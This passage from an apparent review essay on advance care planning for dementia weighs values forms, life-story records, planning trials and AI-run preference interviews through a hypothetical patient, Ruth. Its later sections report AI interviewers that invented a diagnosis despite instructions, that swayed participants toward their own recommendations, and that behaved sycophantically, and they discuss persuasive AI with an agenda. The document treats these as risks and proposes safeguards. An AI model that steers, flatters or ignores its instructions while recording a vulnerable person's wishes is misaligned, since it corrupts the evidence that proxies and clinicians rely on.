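The best-known instrument of this kind is the Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory (PELI). Van Haitsma, Curyto and colleagues tested it on a large sample of older people living in the community (*The preferences for everyday living inventory*). Provider Magazine's *Resident Choice Made Easier* lists its five areas as social contact, personal development, leisure, living environment and daily routine. There is also a version for nursing homes, which an interviewer goes through with the person. The University of Minnesota's *Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory-Nursing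 Home* gives waking time and type of clothes as examples of its topics.

Care homes already use the results. Abbott and Degenholtz (2019), in *We Read His PAL Card at the Funeral*, explain that in 2016 Ohio began counting use of the PELI among the factors that determine part of a nursing home's daily Medicaid payment. Staff can then put a resident's important preferences on a short card, so that everyone caring for the resident knows them.

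The answers are reasonably reliable over a few days. In *Preference Consistency* (2020), nursing home residents answered the PELI twice, five to seven days apart. In ordinary homes, 66% of the second answers matched the first exactly, and 95% met the researchers' looser standard for acceptable agreement. In homes for military veterans, the figures were 56% and 88%. Since a third or more of the answers changed within a week, a proxy should not give much weight to a small difference between two importance ratings. A retest this soon mainly measures the reliability of the questionnaire, and it doesn't show whether values last longer than treatment choices over several years.

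What people consider important may depend on where they live. In *Testing a Preference Tool in Different Care Settings in Germany*, Bergmann, Stacke and colleagues (2021) tried a German translation of the tool with 48 people in nursing homes, home care and adult day care. Preferences about washing and professional care were important in the nursing homes. People receiving care at home also valued social contact and eating and drinking. The sample was small and the groups contained different people, so the study cannot show that moving changes anyone's preferences. There is still good reason to ask again after a move, because a person who has always washed alone has had no reason to think about who should help her. *The PELI-D II Study* (Rommerskirch-Manietta, Manietta and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate inventory of leisure activities that the same German project has since produced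 for adult day services.

*Measuring the Values and Preferences for Everyday Care* (Whitlatch, Feinberg and Tucke, 2005) presents a 24-item scale on everyday care, designed for people with cognitive impairment. The person answers for themselves, and a family carer separately gives a view of what the person values. Such scales cover topics such as keeping one's own daily routine and choosing who helps with care. Researchers have repeatedly found that people with mild to moderate dementia answer questions like these consistently over short periods. Their answers give the proxy current evidence of what they want, though consistency does not establish capacity for a decision as complicated as moving house.

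The paired answers show carers where they are wrong, for example where they underrate everyday concerns, as relatives in Miller's study did. Families can make this comparison before dementia begins. If Ruth and her daughter had both completed the scale when Ruth was 71, they could have discussed every item they disagreed on, and Ruth could have explained what her daughter had missed. The same exercise would work with an AI proxy, which could fill in the carer's answers from Ruth's record while she was still able to point out its mistakes.

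### Ruth's move and her pneumonia

Suppose Ruth completed the original New Mexico form at 71. Under living environment, she wrote that she had lived alone for ten years and liked it, mostly because she could cook when she wanted and nobody hurried her. She would accept help if she became frail, but would hate to be "managed". She was most afraid of being ill among strangers. She would rather spend her money on her own care than save it for her daughter.

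In considering the move, Ruth's daughter need not feel obliged to keep the house as an inheritance. If she visits care homes, she can look for one where residents use the kitchen and get up when they like. She also has reason to find out first whether paid help in the evenings would stop Ruth going out at night, since Ruth was willing to accept help.

But Ruth never wrote whether she would leave her home to be safe, because the form had no question about it. Doukas and McCullough's form might only have made the conflict more obvious, since she could have picked both feeling safe and making her own decisions. Her daughter cannot infer the answer from what most people think, either. Only 15% of Mold's patients considered living in a nursing home worse than death, but this does not mean that the other 85% would be content to live in one.

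If Ruth does move, an inventory of her everyday preferences will be more useful to the staff than anything she wrote about independence. She can also answer parts of it now. She still says she likes her kitchen and hates to be hurried, which agrees with what she wrote nine years earlier.

The decision about Ruth's pneumonia is harder, because an AI proxy could argue convincingly for either tablets at home or treatment in hospital using only her own words. Asked about life-sustaining measures in an irreversible illness such as Alzheimer's disease, Ruth wrote, "I would not want to be kept going for the sake of it." Her daughter could read this as a reason to keep her at home, or she could decide that Ruth was thinking of machines and that a course of antibiotics in hospital is ordinary treatment for an infection that may be curable. Ruth's fear of being ill among strangers is a reason to choose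 the tablets, but her pleasure in her kitchen is a reason to choose the hospital if going there would give her another year of cooking.

The directives in Doukas and McCullough's form address the decision more directly, because they treat intravenous and oral drugs separately. If Ruth had refused intravenous drugs and accepted oral ones, her answers would match the doctor's two plans. Her daughter would still have to ask whether Ruth meant them to apply to a treatable infection in moderate dementia, and Ruth's written reason would help. "I do not want to be treated somewhere strange" applies fully to the hospital, while "I do not want my dying dragged out" applies much less clearly, because Ruth may not be dying.

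## Life narratives and planning conversations led by people

Ruth's daughter could better interpret the line about not being "kept going for the sake of it" if she knew why Ruth included it. Ruth may have watched her husband spend his last month on a ventilator, or she may have been tired and wanted to finish the form. A narrative record would supply that background. It contains the person's life story, including the turning points and the reasons they gave for what they did. A proxy who uses it asks which available choice would best continue that story.

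Toomey (2021) lists this idea, "narrativism", among three philosophical theories about which decisions the law should respect. A narrativist respects a decision that follows from the person's life story. A "cognitivist" looks at how the person's brain is working at the time, and an "essentialist" asks whether the decision fits the values and attributes that define the person. A values history suits an essentialist. A story adds the order of events, so a proxy can see which values the person kept through a hard test and which ones they gave up.

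### Continuing someone else's story

Blustein (1999), in *Choosing for others as Continuing a Life Story*, developed the narrative approach in response to a problem with advance directives. If someone remains the same person only while enough of their memories, beliefs and character continue, then severe dementia may end the existence of the person who signed the directive. The directive would then take effect just as its signer ceased to exist, and it is hard to see why one person's signature should bind another.

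Blustein concedes that this is a serious threat if the question is what makes a person persist over time. He follows the philosopher Marya Schechtman in saying that most people instead want to know what makes actions, experiences and characteristics belong to one person rather than another. On a narrative view, they belong to Ruth because they have a place in her life story. A proxy who decides for Ruth at 80 is adding to that story, and the addition should fit what came before.

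Brudney (2009), in *Beyond Autonomy and Best Interests*, rejected the usual view that we should care what a patient would choose because doing so respects their autonomy. He argued that a patient without capacity is not exercising their will, so there is nothing of that kind to respect. Phillips and Wendler (2014) explain in *Clarifying substituted judgement* that he thought the patient's likely choice mattered for authenticity instead. Choosing as the patient would have chosen keeps their life coherent, with as small a break as possible between the years before and after they lost capacity.

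Brudney holds that authenticity is easier to override than a competent patient's decision. When a person has lived by false beliefs or bad reasoning, their best interests may come first. The family's interests may also be decisive. He still gives priority to a clear instruction in a directive.

Brudney has since become more doubtful about the question itself. *Better Guidance for Surrogates*, an editorial note from 2019, reports his argument that surrogates cannot really decide as the patient would, and should consider the patient's best interests. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) summarises his latest article, which sets out four things that determine how much weight a patient's hypothetical choice deserves: how unified the patient's values were over time, how well they fitted together at any one time, how far the patient had reflected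 on and affirmed them, and how committed the patient was to them.

Brudney compares two Jehovah's Witnesses who would both refuse a blood transfusion. One has been devout for decades. The other converted recently, is not particularly devout and has belonged to several faiths. Brudney thinks the first man's refusal should nearly settle the matter, while the second man's may count for fairly little. A directive from either man could contain the same sentence refusing blood, so a proxy would need a fuller record to tell them apart.

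### More than one way to go on

Most lives could continue in several ways. For example, a man might take risks at sea for 30 years and then become very careful once he has a grandchild. Either accepting or refusing a dangerous operation would seem in character for him.

Phillips and Wendler accept that several options may fit a life equally well. They say the surrogate then has no single correct answer to find, which may be a relief. They compare this to choosing among five favourite restaurants, where the kind of life someone wants to lead does not settle the choice. This is a good reply for small decisions, but it is less comforting when one option is dying at home. Even then, the person's life story may rule out some options, and the proxy can choose among the rest on other grounds, such as comfort or the burden on the family.

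Phillips and Wendler raise a different objection to Brudney, that the life someone led may not be the one they valued. They imagine a man who loved his family but, under the stress of medical decisions, grew angry and ignored their interests, then always apologised afterwards. Continuing the life he led would mean ignoring his family again, which Phillips and Wendler think has little or no value. They propose that surrogates instead promote the "endorsed life", meaning the life the person valued for themselves. If a patient who always avoided needles now needs intravenous antibiotics, the surrogate should ask why she avoided them. A religious objection to injections would be a strong reason to refuse the antibiotics, but a fear that she regretted and thought baseless would not.

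People recording their life story should say which of their past choices they would stand by and which they regret, because a proxy with only a list of events may repeat their mistakes.

People may also tidy their life stories by leaving out quarrels, giving themselves better motives or making accidents look like plans. Schechtman addresses this with a "reality constraint", which *Choosing for others as Continuing a Life Story* takes up. Under this constraint, a person's account of themselves must fit observable facts and, roughly, the story that those around them would tell. A proxy could apply it by comparing the record with old letters, dates and what relatives remember.

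Relatives and carers can also disagree about a person's life story. Birchley (2017), in *‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’*, examined 17 court judgments on whether to stop treating patients who were minimally conscious or in a similar state. In 16 of them the judge drew on someone's character. In *W v M*, the family of a woman with severe brain damage asked the court to let doctors withdraw her artificial nutrition and hydration. They described her as active and strong-willed, and said she would have rejected a life of dependence. Staff at her care home said she responded to music and to her carers. The judge refused the application. Birchley warns that a court contest encourages each side to give a partial account of the person, and that character predicts people's specific wishes less well than the law assumes.

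Hammami and colleagues tested how well relatives know each other's views about the end of life. They asked 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, or parents and children to rank 47 statements on the subject, first for themselves and then as they thought their relative would. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship, the guesses correlated at 0.42 with the relative's real ranking and at 0.68 with the guesser's own. After the researchers controlled for the guesser's own views, the first figure fell to 0.26. Yet participants rated their confidence in deciding for the relative at 3.35 out of 4. They were mostly healthy, with an average age of 35, and ranking statements reveals much less than telling a story. Even so, the results are a good reason to get the story from the person while they can still tell it.

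A person may want to avoid dementia so that their life story has a fitting end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* takes the interest in a coherent life story seriously but argues that a period of senility can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful one. Someone who still enjoys music or company may have more at stake in staying alive. A proxy who considers only how the life story ends could overlook these current interests.

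### Letters, life stories and cards

The narrative directive is the format closest to the theory. In *My Advance Directive*, Klugman describes writing one for himself after his lawyer offered him a tick-box form. He had studied directives for 20 years and remembered a woman who had arrived at an emergency department with an unusually useful one. It described a life she would find worth living, in which she could talk meaningfully with other people, enjoy watching a sporting event and play with her grandchildren. The staff could ask whether treatment was likely to return her to that life, rather than guess whether she would refuse a few days on a ventilator. It was unlikely to, so with her daughter's agreement they gave her comfort care only.

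Klugman's own directive is three and a half pages long. It covers when he would want treatment, what makes his life worth living, where he wants to be, and what should happen if his agent ignores his values. He ties his instructions to his past. He has long eaten fish but not meat, so he wants nobody to feed him mammal meat, and he is an atheist, so he wants no clergy at his bedside. He bases his case for the format on professional experience and one memorable patient. Her case was fairly easy because no treatment could have given her what she wanted. Her directive would have helped less if the doctors had offered a one-in-five chance of it.

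Stanford's Letter Project, led by the geriatrician VJ Periyakoil, gives people a template for a letter to their doctor. The prompts cover what matters most to them, which future milestones they hope to reach, how their family handles bad news and makes medical decisions, what care they do and do not want at the end of life, and what the doctor should do if the family wants something different. Few treatment forms include this last question, and the answer could settle an argument over care. In a randomised trial that Periyakoil and colleagues published in 2017, 400 people completed either the letter or California's traditional directive. Those who wrote the letter rated their document more highly. The trial tested whether people found the documents acceptable, so it cannot show whether a letter leads to better decisions years later.

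Life-story work in dementia care usually begins after the diagnosis. The person, their relatives and care staff collect memories and photographs in a book, a box or a film. This is mainly used in everyday care, where it gives a new carer something to talk about and may explain habits, such as a former baker getting up at four. In a small trial published in 2014, Subramaniam, Woods and Whitaker compared two ways of making a life-story book for 23 care home residents. Some residents made the book with a therapist while reviewing their lives over 12 weeks, and others received one made by relatives as a gift. Quality of life was better in the first group at the end of the 12 weeks, but the difference had disappeared six weeks after everyone had a book, which is encouraging for families who make the book themselves. The trial did not test whether a book helped anyone choose a treatment, and a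 book made to cheer someone up will probably leave out the worst years.

Go Wish is a pack of 36 cards from the Coda Alliance, a Californian charity. Most of the cards carry a wish, such as being free from pain, not being a burden or keeping a sense of humour, and one is blank for the person's own. The person sorts the cards into three piles by importance and then ranks the ten that matter most. Ranking makes them choose between wishes they could rate equally if they scored each one separately. But it is hard to tell from the order alone why a card came first, so the person should talk about each choice and someone should write down what they say.

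Delgado-Guay and colleagues tested the cards with 100 patients with advanced cancer in a trial published in 2016. The wish patients most often rated very important was being at peace with God. Their top wishes changed little when they repeated the exercise within a day, and using the cards did not make them more anxious. Swedish researchers have used an adapted pack to follow people's choices over a longer period.

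### Trials of facilitated planning

In planning conversations, the person answers some of these questions with the future surrogate in the room. The National Academies' *Clinician-Patient Communication and Advance Care Planning* describes a shift in this direction after decades of disappointment with living wills. People would begin early in adult life by discussing their general values and choosing a surrogate, then discuss specific treatments as they aged or became ill. They would still write things down, but not as a substitute for discussion. In a 2013 survey of nearly 2,100 American adults, 90% thought family conversations about the end of life were important, but fewer than 30% had had one.

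One power of attorney form in the UCSF MERI Center's *What Matters Most?* (2026), a workshop pack on directives and values, includes an instruction for the agent to follow the person's directions "as we discussed them". Even an unrecorded conversation can therefore carry authority. A daughter who was there can try to follow those directions, but an AI proxy can't unless someone kept a transcript or notes.

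The best-known evidence for planning comes from Detering, Hancock and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care*. They recruited 309 legally competent inpatients aged 80 or over at a university hospital in Melbourne and followed them for six months or until death. Half received usual care. A trained facilitator also helped the other half reflect on their goals, values and beliefs, consider future treatment, appoint a surrogate and document their wishes. The main outcome was whether the patient's wishes at the end of life were both known and respected.

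Of the 56 patients who died within six months, end-of-life wishes were known and followed for 25 of 29 in the planning group (86%) and 8 of 27 in the control group (30%). Bereaved relatives in the planning group had less stress, anxiety and depression, and patients and families were more satisfied. The trial was published just after the American debate over "death panels", and Phend (2010) reported Sharon Brangman's comment that the results were far removed from those fears.

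The difference is large, but it rests on 56 deaths at one hospital. The outcome also required a patient's wishes to be both known and respected, so a patient whose wishes nobody knew could not meet it, even if she received the care she would have chosen. Part of the gain therefore comes from making wishes known, which is valuable but doesn't prove that planning changed the treatment. Also, at most six months passed between the conversation and its use, while Ruth's record is nine years old.

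Another Australian trial had a less favourable result. *Family involvement in advance care planning for people living with advanced cancer*, a systematic review, includes a study by Johnson and colleagues with 84 pairs of patients and relatives in the planning group and 63 in the control group. Trained nurses met each pair before a visit to the oncologist and could offer information about likely life expectancy. Patients and relatives communicated more, but relatives in the two groups did not differ significantly on whether they thought the patient's wishes had been known and followed. Bereaved relatives' mental well-being improved less in the planning group. The two trials are not directly comparable, because in this one the patients had cancer and the judgements came from their families. Given both results, it is hard to promise that a planning conversation will produce the care a person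 wants.

### The dispute over planning

Sudore and Fried wrote in 2010 that planning should prepare people for decisions in the moment. They proposed that patients choose a suitable surrogate, work out and explain their values over time, and decide how much leeway the surrogate has. A patient who does this may never record a choice about a specific treatment, such as ventilation.

R. Sean Morrison, Diane Meier and Robert Arnold, three specialists in palliative care, criticized the whole practice in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (2021). Their argument resembles Fagerlin and Schneider's case against living wills, but it also covers the conversations meant to improve on them. Morrison and his colleagues thought that decisions near death were too uncertain, emotional and changeable for planning to work reliably. They cited an overview of 80 systematic reviews that found no good evidence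 that planning made care more likely to match patients' goals. They wanted people to name a surrogate and clinicians to learn to talk well with patients and families when a real decision has to be made.

Some of the replies questioned the standard used to judge planning. J. Randall Curtis, an intensive care doctor who helped design the stage-based dementia directive, had recently learned that he had motor neurone disease. In *Three Stories About the Value of Advance Care Planning* (2021), he defended planning partly from his own experience as a patient. Defenders could also cite McMahan, Tellez and Sudore's review of 69 trials, which often found less distress among surrogates and better communication, but had mixed results on whether care matched patients' goals.

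Both sides want a named surrogate and a good conversation at the time of the decision, but they disagree about whether talking years earlier adds anything. Morrison and his colleagues may well be right that the later conversation matters more for a patient with cancer who stays lucid almost to the end. But with dementia, Ruth can no longer take part in that conversation by the time she has pneumonia, and her daughter has to rely on what Ruth said before. Even so, the weak evidence on matching care to goals is a reason to treat that earlier talk as background to the decision rather than as the decision itself.

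### Ruth's story

Suppose that at 71 Ruth told her life story to a trained facilitator, with her daughter in the room, and the facilitator kept a transcript. She recalled that at 58 she took her own mother out of a care home where staff woke everyone at six, and looked after her for two years. At 66, she broke her hip and waited a whole night before calling an ambulance because she dreaded hospital. She hated the ward, but afterwards she told everyone she had been a fool to wait.

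If Ruth's daughter simply continues the life Ruth led, she will keep Ruth away from hospital, as Ruth kept herself away that night. But Ruth regretted the delay, so on Phillips and Wendler's approach her daughter should not repeat it. That regret makes the case for hospital stronger than it looked on the values form, where Ruth wrote only that she was afraid of being ill among strangers. The comparison is imperfect because at 66 Ruth knew why she was on the ward and when she would go home, and at 80 she would not. Her daughter should ask the doctor how much the hospital would improve Ruth's chances and whether she could stay at the bedside, because her presence might remove part of what Ruth feared.

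An AI proxy with the same transcript could write a moving next chapter in which Ruth stays at home and an equally moving one in which she goes to hospital, so how well a chapter reads is no evidence of what she would want. The proxy would help more by finding the remark about being a fool to wait, which her daughter may have forgotten.

The first episode seems to count against a care home, but Ruth's reason was the six o'clock start. During the interview, her daughter said she remembered those two years less fondly than Ruth had described them. Ruth then admitted that she had been exhausted and said she would never ask the same of her daughter. The transcript includes this exchange only because her daughter knew the story and was there to challenge it.

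Ruth's story rules out her daughter giving up her job to look after Ruth full time, which she might otherwise feel obliged to offer. It also rules out any care home that wakes residents on a schedule. Paid evening help or a home with a relaxed routine would fit. Her daughter could try the evening help for a fortnight and see whether Ruth still goes out at night.

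## Interviews conducted by AI

Few people can bring together a trained facilitator and a relative with a good memory, as Ruth did. An AI system can hold a similar conversation at any hour, at little cost, and save every word. But it also chooses the questions and usually writes the summary, so it can shape the record far more than a printed form can.

### How an interview proceeds

Suppose that at 71 Ruth talks to a chatbot instead. It starts with an open question, "What does a good day look like for you?", and Ruth describes cooking, listening to the radio and having nobody hurry her. It asks which part of cooking she would miss most, and she says deciding when to eat. It then gives her a hypothetical choice between staying at home with a serious risk of falling and moving somewhere safer that serves meals at fixed times. Ruth says she would stay. The chatbot reads back a summary, "Ruth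 would rather risk a fall than leave her home", and asks what is wrong with it. She adds, "as long as I still know it's my home."

Nine years later, a proxy with only the first version might keep Ruth at home even after she had stopped recognising it. With the correction, her daughter has to ask whether Ruth still knows where she is. She probably does, because she still says she likes her kitchen. Her answer to the dilemma is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people often mispredict how they will feel in such situations.

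Software for these conversations predates today's language models. In *Talk About Death* (Utami, Bickmore and colleagues, 2017), older adults discussed end-of-life planning with an animated virtual agent. They were comfortable with the subject, and their anxiety about death fell. Virtual agents at the time mostly followed scripts, so their follow-up questions had to be written in advance, whereas a language model can generate new ones from what the person has just said.

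Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) modelled the AI interviewer in *PreCare* on human practice. They watched doctors, nurses and social workers run five planning consultations at a hospital in Taiwan. One social worker recalled a patient who said nothing during a consultation and then chose every treatment. When the shocked family kept asking questions, they learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity, and the patient quickly changed the decision. PreCare's chatbot therefore asks one question at a time and follows up on thin answers. After an early tester said it asked few follow-up questions suited to their answers, the team added a step that scores each answer for relevance, appropriateness and content.

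### Judging cases and describing values

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general method called generative active task elicitation. A language model questions a person, and a model then uses the transcript to predict how that person would judge new cases. The method aims to minimise a weighted sum of the effort the interview takes from the person and the disagreement between the model's later choices and the person's own.

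Researchers tested AI interviews that used open questions, yes-or-no questions or "edge cases", specific examples for the person to judge. The 388 participants spent up to five minutes either in one of these interviews or giving their preferences in another way, such as writing a paragraph. They were asked which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. One participant thought it acceptable to steal from a large company to feed a family, but not to get back at the company. A general statement about theft would probably have missed that distinction.

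The interviews improved predictions in all three subjects, although for email addresses only the edge cases made a statistically significant difference. Yes-or-no questions did better than people's own written paragraphs in every setting, but some of those differences could have been due to chance. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing. One participant wrote that an email address should have one of two endings, then accepted an address with a third. Someone writing about care could also state a rule and then abandon it in a real case, so a record should include judgements about cases as well as general statements. None of the tasks was medical. In later work, Andukuri and colleagues used simulated conversations to train a model to ask more useful questions (*STaR-GATE*, 2024).

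In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed an interview that produces a "values card". They define values as the things a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough to talk intimately, but only the second check expresses a value.

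The chatbot usually begins by asking what the person pays attention to in similar choices. If the person replies with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. If the person is stuck, it can ask about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it. It then turns the answers into a card with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person looks for. The person can edit the card until they are satisfied.

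Ruth's card might be titled "My own pace" and list "chances to decide what happens next" and "people who wait for me to finish". A carer could act on these details more easily than on the word "independence". The format might also have helped the stroke patient's son and daughter, who disagreed about what he meant by that word.

In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans, 97% arrived at a values card, and the process took a median of 15 minutes. About 89% felt well represented by the process. Participants were saying how a chatbot should answer other people's difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, rather than planning their own care. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later position paper by Edelman and colleagues, argues for richer descriptions of values in institutions as well as AI systems, but it does not test the cards in medicine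 either.

The two methods would work well together. A card records what Ruth means by a value but not how much risk she would accept for it, which a few well-chosen cases could show.

### Choosing the next question

Nobody can answer questions for ever, and an older or ill person may tire after a few minutes. One way to choose the next question is by its expected information gain:

*expected information gain = uncertainty about the person before the answer − average uncertainty after it*

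Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. For two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when the two are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

Suppose the system assigns a 50% probability to Ruth putting staying at home first and 50% to her putting safety first. A possible question is, "Would you stay at home despite a high risk of a serious fall?" If 90% of people who put home first would say yes, and 10% of those who put safety first would, then a yes from Ruth raises the probability that she puts home first to 90%, and a no lowers it to 10%. Either answer reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the question yields about 0.53 bits of information.

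Now suppose the system asks whether she prefers a quiet evening to company, and the two groups say yes 60% and 40% of the time. Her answer would only move the probability to 60% or 40%, leaving about 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the question yields about 0.03 bits. The system would need at least 19 such questions to match the expected information from the question about falling. "Do you want carers to treat you with respect?" would yield nothing if 95% of both groups said yes. The importance ratings in the previous studies had the same weakness, since nearly everyone wanted comfort.

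The value of a question also depends on what the person has already said. If Ruth has said yes to the question about falling, a second question with the same 90/10 split, whose answer depends on her profile alone, would add only about 0.21 bits, so the system might do better to ask about a different subject.

These calculations assume that someone has listed the right profiles and knows how people with each one would answer. If Ruth wanted to stay at home only while she recognised it, she would fit neither profile, but the system could still become very confident that one of them was right. The answer to a question can also reveal a lot about Ruth without helping with any decision she will face. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Chajewska, Koller and Parr addressed this second problem by valuing each question by how much its answer would improve the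 decision, and they stopped asking once the expected loss from a poor recommendation was small enough.

Li and colleagues prompted a model to ask informative questions and left explicit measures of uncertainty to future work. Handa and colleagues took up those measures in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), where a statistical method selects what to ask and a language model words the question. The AI interviews that researchers have tried in care planning are simpler, and either use fixed questions or scenarios or follow up on answers that seem incomplete.

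### The emergency department study

Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues tested a spoken AI interview with 55 patients in an American emergency department (*Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, 2026). The patients' mean age was 74. Twenty qualified because of an illness such as heart failure or metastatic cancer, and 35 because they were at least 70. All had to speak English and have the capacity to consent.

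Each patient spoke to the system through a tablet. The system asked what a good day looked like, what they understood about their medical problems and what mattered most to them in future care. It also asked whether they had told the people closest to them what care they would accept if they got sicker, and what would be most important if time became short. It could ask up to two clarifying questions after a brief or ambiguous answer. The researchers slowed its speech by 10%, made it wait longer during pauses, and instructed it not to give a diagnosis, a prognosis or treatment advice. A staff member stayed in case of problems but did not guide the conversation.

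Forty-nine patients finished, and conversations lasted 4.5 minutes on average. Fifty-two patients rated the system completely respectful, but only 36 gave the top rating for ease of conversation. Over 90% rated its acceptability positively according to the results section, but 46 of the 55, or 84%, found it acceptable according to a caption. Patients gave the system 4.25 out of 5 for making them feel heard and understood, compared with 4.49 for their doctors. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small cannot establish that the two were equally good.

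Six conversations were left unfinished, four of them because of technical failures. In one, the system invented a diagnostic statement, despite its instructions. Two others got stuck repeating questions, and one lost its sound. Of the other two unfinished conversations, one ended at the patient's request and the other because clinical staff interrupted. All four technical failures happened in the first 23 conversations. The team traced them to a fault in how the system stored the recent conversation and saw none after fixing it. That is encouraging, but no failures in about 32 later conversations is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

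When some seriously ill patients became tearful, the system replied with phrases such as "I completely understand". Doctors learn to avoid this wording because it claims an experience they may not share.

The study had no control group, and it did not test whether the answers were accurate or changed anyone's care. The script included no dilemma or summary for the patient to correct. The study does show that many older patients will talk to such a system for five minutes in a stressful place. Such an interview would have come too late for Ruth, who would probably have lacked the capacity to consent when she arrived with pneumonia.

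### Other trials in care planning

Hsu and colleagues asked 12 people to use a planning website with and without its AI assistants. Participants wrote an average of 358 words with the assistants and 88 without, and 11 of the 12 preferred having them. Longer answers give a proxy more information, but they are not necessarily more considered. One participant said the chatbot made them want to reply quickly and left them less time to think. A participant in a separate usability test did not use the skip button because they felt bad about not responding after the website had answered them.

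In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore to train an AI proxy. Each person stated some general preferences, then decided whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in each of five situations. After each decision they saw the system's recommendation and gave feedback, which the system used in the next round. One participant said that without a description of the suffering involved she would simply accept CPR, because she would assume she would return to normal. The study offers the most direct evidence of how an AI system can influence people's choices.

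Two projects from this summer use chatbots differently. *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot for the families of nursing home residents in Hong Kong, but only the protocol has been published so far. *A Large Language Model–Driven System for Advance Care Planning Training* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates planning conversations so that health workers can practise. Hospitals may also accept software more easily if it supports a human interviewer. In *Balancing Efficiency and Empathy* (Wang, 2025), 11 emergency care providers were interested in help with gathering information, guiding conversations and writing notes, but worried about losing human connection and clinical autonomy.

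### When the interview creates the preference

The chief risk is that an AI interview records a preference it helped to create. Psychologists have long argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of retrieving one they already had. Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). This seems especially likely in care planning, since the professionals in Taiwan said that most patients had never considered their own view of the end of life. Fagerlin and Schneider pointed out that wording alone can also change people's choices about treatment.

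An interview can usefully influence a person's choices by giving them relevant facts. One PreCare user learned that CPR fails more often than it succeeds, and decided to refuse all the life-sustaining treatments on the list. Without that information, the user would probably have accepted them all. This was a good reason to change their mind about CPR, but the list also included antibiotics for severe infections, and the success rate of CPR isn't relevant to those. A good interviewer would have asked about antibiotics separately before recording the refusal.

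The results from Sim and colleagues are more worrying. They report that participants agreed with the AI proxy in 65 of 75 decisions (87%), but its recommendation matched the participant's original choice in only 56 (75%). In the other 19, the proxy contradicted the participant, who then came round to its view nine times. The study does not establish whether these participants noticed something they had missed or gave way to a fluent explanation. One participant said that she did not know how to speak for herself, but the system gave her words for what she was feeling. Many people would value that help, but she might adopt the words even if they fit only roughly.

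Leading questions could do more harm in a conversation than on a form, because a chatbot can build on a mistaken answer. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan and colleagues showed people a video of a crime, then had a chatbot ask some of them deliberately misleading questions. Those questioned by the chatbot formed more than three times as many immediate false memories as those who had no intervention. The researchers could check the memories against the video, but there is no such record for checking a person's values.

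A leading question would also distort the calculation of information gain. Suppose the system asks Ruth about falling in a tone that suggests admiration for people who stay at home, and this raises the share of people who put safety first but still say yes from 10% to 50%. A yes from Ruth should then raise the probability that she puts home first to only 64%. A system that still used the old figures would raise it to 90% and stop asking too soon.

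Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users, is another problem. Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found it in several AI assistants and traced it partly to training on human ratings, because people often prefer answers that match their views. A sycophantic interviewer might praise Ruth's first answer and never test it. One participant in Singapore complained that the AI proxy was "just very agreeable" and did not help him break down the scenarios.

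An interviewer with an agenda could do much more harm. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Those systems were trying to persuade, and the study did not test interviews about values, but its results are a good reason to ask who runs the interview. An insurer or a chain of care homes would have a financial interest in Ruth's answers, and she would find it hard to notice a slight, consistent slant in the questions.

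The most reassuring result comes from Li and colleagues, who found no difference in how people judged test cases after an AI interview and after only writing down their preferences. But they compared the proportion of each group that said yes, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The study also covered preferences such as which articles people like, and most people have firmer views about those than about ventilation in advanced dementia.

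### Safeguards and whether they work

Researchers have already built some protections into their systems, and others would be easy to add.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The person answers before seeing any suggestion from the AI | Sim and colleagues used this, which is how the nine changes came to light; they did not test whether it reduced influence |
| Doctors and social workers check that the information is balanced | Hsu and colleagues used this but did not compare it with unchecked information |
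| The person edits the summary | Klingefjord and colleagues found high satisfaction but did not test whether people notice errors |
| The interviewer asks the same dilemma in opposite wordings | Wording changes answers about treatment, but none of these studies tested this check in an AI interview |
| A different system or a human repeats the key questions some days later | None of these studies tested this |
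| The record keeps the questions and the person's own words beside the summary | Some studies saved transcripts, but none tested whether they help a proxy detect influence |

Asking for Ruth's answer first mainly helps by preserving evidence. If she changes her mind after the chatbot speaks, her daughter can see both answers and what came between them. Editing the summary is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a tired or polite person may approve whatever they see. The chatbot could instead offer two plausible summaries and ask which is closer and what is wrong with each.

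A fairly simple trial could measure how much AI interviewers influence the preferences they record. Researchers could randomly assign people to interviewers that lean slightly towards or against treatment, then have a neutral person repeat the main questions a month later. If the two groups' answers differed at first but not a month later, the interviewers had probably created some of the recorded preferences. A difference that persisted would be more troubling and harder to dismiss.

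None of these studies tested the safeguards in people with early cognitive impairment, who may need them most. Some of the emergency patients may have had mild impairment, but the study reports no separate results for them. Someone with poor short-term memory may forget the start of a dilemma before reaching the end, or accept a summary because they cannot recall what they said. Several participants in Singapore, who were aged 41 to 68, already found the AI proxy's text hard to take in or too stiff.

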